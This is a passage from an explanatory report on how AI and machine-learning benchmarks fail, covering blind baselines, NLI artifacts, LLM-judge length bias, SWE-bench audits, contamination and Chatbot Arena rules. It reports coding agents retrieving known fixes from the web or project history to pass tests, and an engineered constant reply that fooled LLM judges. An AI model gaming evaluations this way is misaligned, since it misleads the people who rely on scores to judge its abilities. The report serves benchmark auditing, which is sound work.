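The list of permitted actions was a problem again in a harder version of SMACv2, which hides most enemies from most agents. At first, hiding them made little difference to the win rate. Ellis and colleagues think the agents had learned to favour attacking and to rely on the list to rule out targets they could not reach. When the researchers removed the list, hiding enemies made the battles much harder to win.

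### Simple methods and motionless robots

A related check leaves the input unchanged but restricts what the system can do with it. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) tried this in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, using a popular set of tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In these tasks, a program must make a simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid, move forward. Most researchers were training neural networks to do this with increasingly complicated methods.

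Mania and colleagues used a controller that multiplies the body's sensor readings by a table of numbers to get the force at each joint, with no neural network. To train it, they tried a small random change to the table and the opposite change, then shifted the table towards whichever earned more reward, in proportion to the difference. They repeated this with many random changes at a time.

On the humanoid, considered one of the hardest tasks, this method found controllers that averaged a reward above 11,500, the highest reported until then. On three tasks it also reached a set level of reward with less experience than two well-known methods that train neural networks. But on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, a method called Soft Actor-Critic got more than twice as much reward. The tasks therefore didn't require neural networks, although a network could sometimes do better. This made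 a high reward on them weak evidence for any complicated new method.

The humanoid task's reward was also flawed, because it gives five points for every time step the body stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps. A humanoid that stands still therefore scores almost 5,000. Earlier papers had treated the task as learned at 2,500 or 5,280 points, and standing still easily passes the lower threshold and comes close to the higher one. Mania and colleagues raised the threshold to 6,000.

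Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) noticed a similar problem in a task called Swimmer, which they describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. A body that curls up and flails without swimming earns about 130 points. The learning curve rises as if training had succeeded, and only a video reveals the problem. One of the Swimmer thresholds that Mania and colleagues took from earlier work was 128.25, which the flailing body would just pass. Their method later reached 361, so it had learned something better than flailing, but the time it took to reach 128.25 doesn't measure how fast it learned to swim.

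### How many training runs a comparison needs

Comparing a simple method with a complicated one also requires knowing how much their scores vary by chance. Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant. Papers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only their best runs. If scores follow a bell curve, reporting the best five of ten runs raises the average by about 0.74 standard deviations without any improvement in the method.

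Results also depended on which implementation of an algorithm researchers used. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, and the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who used the last as a baseline could report a large gain over TRPO even if the new method did no better than the first implementation. Weak baselines had misled search researchers in the same way.

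Because random search takes little compute, Mania and colleagues could repeat their experiment with 100 seeds. On five of the six tasks, about 70% of runs succeeded, but only 20% did on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Their main comparisons had used three seeds, to match other researchers' practice, which is too few to estimate a success rate like that.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how often small samples of runs mislead. They studied Atari 100k, a version of the ALE that gives programs only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Published results mostly came from three or five runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

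Many of the published scores were well above or below the algorithm's average. DER was probably better than its rival OTR, although its published score was lower. DER also scored far above a newer algorithm, CURL, when both were judged by their highest score during training. CURL had appeared better because its published score was its highest during training, while DER's was its score at the end.

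Researchers usually summarized Atari 100k results by the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, which few laboratories have the computing power to do. On the full ALE, five runs of one algorithm on 50 games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. The median also hides failures, because scoring zero on 12 of the 26 games can leave it unchanged.

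Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. To calculate it, researchers pool the scores from all runs and games, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. The result varies much less between small samples than the median does, and one game with very high scores can't dominate it as it can an ordinary mean. Complete failure on a few games may still not lower the interquartile mean, so they also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores and giving a range of uncertainty for every summary.

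These statistics help separate luck from a real difference in score, but they don't show what caused the difference. Without sticky actions, the Brute would have kept its lead on Space Invaders no matter how many times researchers reran it.

### Judging an inference without the premise

In language research, the clearest use of an input-blind baseline was on natural language inference. In this task, a program reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether another, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). To build SNLI, a large dataset released in 2015, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

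Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of words occurred in them. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

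The crowd workers' shortcuts explain most of this. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker wrote vaguely that at least three people were there. For the neutral sentence, the worker invented a motive, that she was providing for her family. For the contradiction, the worker added "not". Across SNLI, words such as "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, as did "cat", probably because many captions were about dogs. Long hypotheses tended to be neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the strongest signs of entailment.

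To find out whether the leading models relied on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those the blind classifier had labelled correctly ("easy") and those it had not ("hard"). The best of three models, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the other two showed similar gaps. DIIN's score on the hard items was still far above chance, so it must also have used the premise. The gap may exaggerate its dependence on cues, because on many hard items the cues point to the wrong label. But its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it could draw inferences.

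Gururangan and colleagues released the hard items as extra test sets. They doubted that deleting the easy items would repair the data. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then occur mainly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a new cue. The fault was in how words were distributed across the labels, not in any individual item, so reading the items one at a time would not have revealed it.

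Replacing the crowd workers with language models didn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label model-written hypotheses without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on the crowd-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns in their hypotheses.

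Researchers were still correcting for SNLI's cues in 2026. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight during training to examples that a hypothesis-only model can easily classify. Accuracy on SNLI with and without this correction differed by 0.2 percentage points. That difference doesn't show whether the corrected model relies more on the premise, because SNLI's ordinary test set contains the same cues as its training set.

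### Flaws that a blind baseline misses

If a blind baseline scores well, the test has a flaw, but a poor score doesn't prove the test is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) by building absurd versions of SNLI on which such a baseline scores poorly.

One version of the dataset has three copies of every item, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the label itself. Each hypothesis appears with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, but a program given the premise can read the answer from it. A premise-only baseline would detect this, so another version puts one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis. The two words together determine the label, but neither does so alone. Neither baseline can then detect the code, while a program given both sentences could get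 a perfect score without understanding either.

Real data has milder versions of this problem. Feng and colleagues trained a stronger hypothesis-only classifier, based on BERT, which scored 70.1% on SNLI. When they added the last noun of the premise to its input, its score rose to 74.6%. With that extra word, the classifier solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The training data contained several children smiling at cameras, paired with false hypotheses about crying, so the classifier predicted contradiction, even though nobody could infer that from the word "camera".

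Using blind baselines to build a dataset has the same limit, because each baseline tests one guess about how a system might exploit the test, and no one can list all the ways. SWAG, a test of common-sense reasoning, uses wrong answers selected so that a group of weak and partly blind classifiers could not spot them. BERT, which was given the full input, then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this procedure may produce items just hard enough to fool the classifiers used to select them.

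### Chatbots that ignore the question

Unlike classification tasks, open-ended questions to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot responds to 805 instructions, and the judge, a version of GPT-4, compares each response with one from a fixed reference model. The score is the chatbot's win rate.

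An early problem was that AlpacaEval's judge tended to rate longer answers higher. The benchmark's reference model has a 50% win rate against itself by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) reported that this rate rose to 64.3% when they told the model to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

They corrected for this with a regression on the judge's past decisions:

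P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The model term represents the chatbot's quality relative to the reference model, the length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and the instruction term adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the chatbot if the answers had been equally long. Suppose a chatbot has a model term of −0.4, a length term of 0.6 and an instruction term of zero. Its raw win rate is logistic(0.2), or 55%, and its corrected win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

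Dubois and colleagues also anticipated a way to abuse the correction. A developer could truncate the chatbot's answers to instructions it handles badly, and the regression would then attribute those losses to short answers and restore the lost points. To prevent this, they penalise large length effects, so that the regression attributes losses to the chatbot before it attributes them to length.

With the correction, the reference model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% as its verbosity changed. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, though the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The chatbots that lost the most places were open-source ones trained on human feedback, and Dubois and colleagues think their developers may have been exploiting the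 bias. Some of the bias remained after the correction, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected score from 23% to 29% just by asking for different lengths.

Six months after the correction appeared, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these benchmarks with a program that gives the same reply to every instruction. The reply doesn't answer any of the instructions, so a human judge would never prefer it.

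| Benchmark | Best verified model | Constant reply |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected win rate) | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 8.96 | 9.55 |

The length correction made the problem worse by adding almost ten points to the constant reply's raw AlpacaEval win rate of 76.9%, because the reply was short. Keeping the test questions secret would not have helped either, since Zheng and colleagues developed the reply without them. Two simple defences they tried also failed.

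The successful constant reply was deliberately engineered, whereas the blind StarCraft agents found their strategy through ordinary training. Naive constant replies, such as "Pick me!", won less than 1% of comparisons. The result therefore doesn't show that any chatbot on the leaderboard had earned its place unfairly, but it does show that a judge's good record with honest entrants doesn't guarantee that it will score an engineered reply correctly. In AlpacaEval's checks, a GPT-4 judge had matched the majority of human raters 69% of the time, slightly more often than individual humans did (66%), and its ranking of chatbots had correlated with the human ranking at 0.97.

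### Agents that do nothing

Newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The simplest blind baseline is an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database. The scoring program checks whether the database ends in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain certain text.

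*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In one airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

An idle agent does even better by comparison when the score rewards consistency. One τ-bench metric counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. A real agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task would succeed eight times in a row on only 17% of tasks, while the idle agent would still score 38%.

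*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the same scoring program by replaying recorded runs and found slightly fewer free points among the shop tasks, 5 of 115. The program could detect a wrong action, since corrupting a single database entry in a successful run reduced its score to zero, but it couldn't distinguish a justified refusal from inactivity. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a simpler failure in another scoring program. An agent that was supposed to summarise a book chapter opened the file, stopped without writing anything and received full credit.

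Designers can build this check into the score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must label large amounts of data, replaces every missing answer with an uninformative one, such as a random label. It then rescales the result:

relative gain = (score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The baseline is the score for giving only uninformative answers, so an agent that delivers nothing gets zero. On τ-bench's airline tasks, where the baseline would be 38%, an agent that completed half the tasks would have a relative gain of (50 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 19%. This calculation may be too harsh on an agent that refused for the right reasons. Pairing each refusal task with a similar one in which the refund is due would be fairer, because an idle agent would fail one task in each pair. Giving zero for doing nothing is a low standard for a benchmark. The coding benchmark SWE-bench meets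 that standard, since its tasks include tests that the unmodified program fails, but it has had other faults.

Blind baselines have also exposed flaws in benchmarks that ask a model to read the record of an agent's failed run and identify the step where it went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use only a step's position in the record. On 34 airline failures by one small model, position alone could yield a score of 0.88. Replaying τ-bench's failed runs confirmed a decisive mistake in only 11% of them. In the rest, the step is labelled by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up, so choosing the last step is almost always right. When the researchers counted only failures with a confirmed mistake, knowing the position gave almost no advantage.

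A high score for a position rule doesn't prove that the models under test use position, just as the Brute's success didn't mean that DQN had memorised its games. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests for such reliance on a cue by editing the record to move one cue while leaving the actual mistake in place. If the model's answer changes, the cue must be responsible. The study also checks whether accuracy drops after the edit, because a model can depend on a cue without following it to its new place.

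## Auditing the test items and the leaderboard's rules: coding benchmarks and chatbot rankings

SWE-bench's tests fail an agent that does nothing, but some also reject correct solutions. Finding these faulty tests requires someone to read the tasks. Engineers working for OpenAI did this twice in 2026, and each time the company withdrew its support for a benchmark it had recommended.

### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

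SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it. Each task begins with a report about one of 12 open-source Python projects, whose developers later fixed the problem. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). A scoring program then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

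- tests that fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which catch damage to the rest of the program

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test, and the score is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds.

The developers wrote the tests in the first group to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other changes that would also solve the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning in the exact words they had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't read. An agent that made the setting work instead would fail the test.

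OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators tried to remove such tasks. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault. In August 2024 they released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at best 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Some of the increase came from the new set having a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

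Companies soon reported a Verified score with almost every new model, and OpenAI also used the score when judging how dangerous its models' autonomy might be.

### The tasks that models kept failing

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either the remaining tasks were very hard or something was wrong with them. OpenAI selected for review the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

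They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that the task description never mentioned. For a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gives the function another name crashes before any test runs. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. For example, the developers of SymPy, an algebra library, had fixed three reported problems together, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one of the reports. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

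The 59.4% error rate applies only to the difficult tasks the audit selected. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, so the whole benchmark's error rate is at least that high; nobody rechecked the other 362. If no honest solver could pass any of the 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the leaders were already within three points of it. The slowdown therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models had stopped improving.

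The research group Epoch AI had been more confident in the benchmark, estimating that 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed. It based this partly on the fact that the projects' maintainers (the developers who decide which changes to accept) had accepted all the original fixes. Their approval is a good reason to trust those fixes, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept other correct fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

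### Answers remembered from training

The faulty tasks also exposed contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't specified in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. At 0.2 points each, the 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI did not show that memorization explained all 31 solutions, but on tasks like these a model that has memorized the fix has a large advantage over one that relies on programming skill alone.

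OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt them about each task. GPT-5 had the answer and 15 turns to draw out any details the other model had memorized. Another model graded how much task-specific detail came back, and a further check ensured that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini, given only one task's ID number, reproduced parts of the description and the exact line of code that the fix had changed.

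This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores, because a model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. When OpenAI launched Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. By 2026 it had examples, and on 23 February it announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, until better ones were ready.

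### SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI had released SWE-Bench Pro five months earlier. Its announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), promised more varied and difficult tasks and code models had not seen. Some tasks came from start-ups' private code, and 731 were public. According to Scale Labs, top models scored about 23% on the public tasks, compared with more than 70% on Verified.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged developers not to follow it. The post reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. OpenAI had reviewed only tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find lenient ones. The random sample turned up many lenient tests. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but every test supplies one. The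 audit also found a task whose tests predate the developers' fix for a bug that made "is not one of" mean the same as "is one of", so a correct program fails.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's own later audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and studying the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives a simple example, a task whose description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two.

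The retraction came on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The recommendation had lasted 135 days.

By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. The engineers thought that 9.4% of the tasks were broken mainly because their tests were too lenient. Most of the other broken tasks, nearly 25% of the benchmark, should have been hard for an honest solver to pass, so the highest honest score should have been about 75%. Lucky guesses could raise that score, since a model may happen to choose the function name that a test expects. But models could also get the answer more directly.

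### Agents that looked up the fix

Agents often have access to the internet, and the real fixes are on GitHub. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix. Usually the agent had found it on the web, but sometimes it had found it in the project's own change history, which was still in Cursor's copy of the benchmark.

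Jain then deleted the history and blocked the internet, except for downloads of standard software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point, so the restrictions probably did little to lower the score of an agent that wasn't looking up answers.

The 63% figure overstates the damage. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points, but it would have lost about 55 if it had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, so it evidently copied many fixes that it could have written. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its own model lost the most points in the study.

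When Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified, it blocked network access and removed later changes from the repository history. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed those changes too. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from quite different tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail showing who reviewed the tasks, which unstated details the tests require, what protects against leaks, and how systems score on the sound tasks alone. OpenAI did not meet this standard, because it published its conclusions about both benchmarks without its verdict on each task.

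### How to tell when the top scores have bunched

OpenAI began its audit of Verified because progress had slowed. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a formula for deciding when the leading scores are too close to tell apart. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a benchmark of n items:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

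saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE estimates how much the two scores could differ by chance, and R is the actual gap divided by SE. If the five leaders are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Verified has 500 items and had a top score of 80.9%. Suppose the fifth-best system scored 75%. Then s₁(1 − s₁) is 0.155, s₅(1 − s₅) is 0.188, and √500 is 22.4, so SE is √(0.342/22.4) = 0.124. The gap between the two scores is 0.059, or 0.48 times the SE, which gives an index of e^(−0.23), or about 0.80. By this measure Verified was highly saturated, even though the best system failed about a fifth of the tasks.

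That verdict depends on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to divide by √n in the standard error, where the ordinary formula divides by n. They did this to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating their comparison. Dividing by n (500) instead of √n (22.4) reduces SE to 0.026 and the index to 0.006, which counts as very low saturation. When they tested this change on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether to retire one.

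The index also can't show why scores have bunched. Five systems tied at 30% would have an index of 1, the same as five tied at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation, and mention noise, faults in the benchmark and limits of current models as possible causes. Distinguishing between these causes requires an inspection like OpenAI's.

Of 60 language-model benchmarks scored with the index, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, though this is partly a result of the formula. With 10,000 items instead of 500, the same two scores would have an index of 0.36.

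Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. Private items also prevent models from memorising answers, which is worth doing even if scores eventually bunch together. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected resisted saturation better than others of similar age. However, the types of benchmark differed considerably in age, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the experts.

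### Fresh test sets

Another way to audit a benchmark is to write new items by the original procedure and test the old systems on them. If researchers have been fitting their methods to the old items, scores should fall, and they should fall most for the methods fitted most closely.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports how systems developed on ImageNet, the most influential benchmark in image recognition, performed on 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed, and each point that a system had gained on the old images was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. The improvements were real, even though researchers had been comparing systems on the same images for years and had good reason to expect that the gains might not carry over.

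Scores most likely fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues chose the photographs whose labels people agreed on most, scores returned to about their old level. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the fall to a subtle bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the two sets (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). After they corrected for it, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A lower score on new items is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless some systems fall much further than others.

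GSM8K is a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, and its text is all over the internet. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write more than 1,000 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading ones scored about the same on both. Models that were better at predicting GSM8K's wording, a sign that they had seen it in training, also tended to have larger drops. Even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems.

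### Chatbot Arena and its private tests

Chatbot Arena has no fixed items to memorise, because the users who vote on its chatbots also write the questions. The site turns the votes into ratings, using a formula like the one for chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A chatbot rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, and one rated 10 points higher should win 51.4%.

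*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site's rules. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site also shared its data unequally. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark built from users' questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

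The site's operators replied that they had announced private testing publicly and offered it to every developer. They also pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment did not measure human voters' responses. They defended the testing of 27 versions by arguing that a company does nothing wrong when it releases the best one, because the released model really is better.

The reply is right about part of the effect. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by luck, enough to turn an even match into a predicted 53% win rate. New votes after the release would gradually remove that excess. If the versions differed in quality, the company would deservedly keep the rest of its advantage.

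New votes don't help if the versions differ in how well they please voters rather than in how useful they are. A cheerful, elaborately formatted answer may win votes this month and next month too. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, and it reached second place. The public version later ranked 32nd. The operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it, and tightened the rules. Singh and colleagues, who audited the leaderboard, also had a conflict of interest, since several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on it. But their strongest findings, on the number of private versions and the unequal shares of data, concern facts that the operators could have published themselves.

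### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a perfect set of tests would show only that a program works. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI and 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing who had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches.

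METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches won approval on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted rate of 50%. By this measure, maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Some rejected patches were only untidy, but others had errors that the tests missed, such as breaking other code or not fixing the original problem.

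The models had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human contributor could revise it after a maintainer's comments. The study therefore shows that a Verified score overstated how much finished work an agent would produce, but not that the agents were incapable of producing it. Approval rates also rose from older models to newer ones, so the study does not show decoupling either. They seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but the difference was weak and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had held the record.

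OpenAI and METR asked different questions, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct patch could fail, and found that most of the difficult tasks they reviewed had unfair tests. METR's maintainers judged whether particular failed patches were good enough to accept, and in only one of 27 tasks had the tests rejected a patch they would accept. Both findings can be true, because a patch can be bad even when the tests are unfair. METR's sample was also small and did not concentrate on the tasks that were hardest for models.

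FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to score patches by the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They listed the conditions a patch must meet to be accepted, along with less important signs of quality. A patch that fails any essential condition scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the points. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. This figure is an average of partial scores, not the share of its patches that maintainers would accept.

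The design addresses several faults of the older benchmarks. When a correct patch uses different names from the original, a language model adapts the tests to fit. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, which shows that they test something. Each task's author also has to test the scoring, first by trying to pass with a deliberately bad patch and then by writing a good patch that differs from the expected one.

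It is still hard to separate unfair hidden requirements from reasonable expectations. One task is to add a function and use it to print every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, but the patch scores zero because a later change to the function could separate the lines. Many maintainers would object to such code, though it might be unfair to fail an agent for it when the task description doesn't mention the problem.

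FrontierCode uses tests and a language model to apply maintainers' rules to patches, but no maintainer reads the patches it scores. The benchmark could therefore develop the same problems as other LLM judges. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy over SWE-Bench Pro, but they define this inconsistently, first as fewer bad patches accepted and elsewhere as fewer errors of both kinds, bad patches accepted and good patches rejected. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which also prevents outsiders from auditing them as they audited SWE-Bench Pro. On its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Epoch AI labels that version "Not enough info".

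Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported that its new model scored 50.0% on the 100 main tasks of version 1.1, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 27 October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks from more projects, with solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. The company published scores on both versions for six models.

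| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last on version 2.0 and lost more points than any other model. GSM1k revealed the same pattern in arithmetic, and it would be expected if Cognition had fitted the model, perhaps unintentionally, to the style of the older tasks. But version 2.0 also uses a different kind of task, and SWE-2 may simply be worse at larger jobs. It had already scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. Testing SWE-2 on new tasks of the same size and difficulty as those in version 1.1 would show which explanation is right.

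## Getting a field to stop using a discredited metric: how long it takes and what delays it

Cognition could replace the first version of FrontierCode within a year because it owns the benchmark. Nobody owns BLEU, and translation researchers were still reporting it 19 years after Callison-Burch and colleagues published their counterexamples.

### Nine scores compared

The table lists when nine scores were adopted, were first shown to fail, were officially revised and fell out of use. "None" under official revision means no organiser or maintainer is known to have withdrawn the score or changed its rules. For scores still in use, the last column counts up to the latest year with evidence of use.

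| Score | Adopted | First demonstration | Official revision | Disuse | Demonstration to revision | Demonstration to disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2002 | 2006 | 2022 | In use in 2025 | 16 years | At least 19 years |
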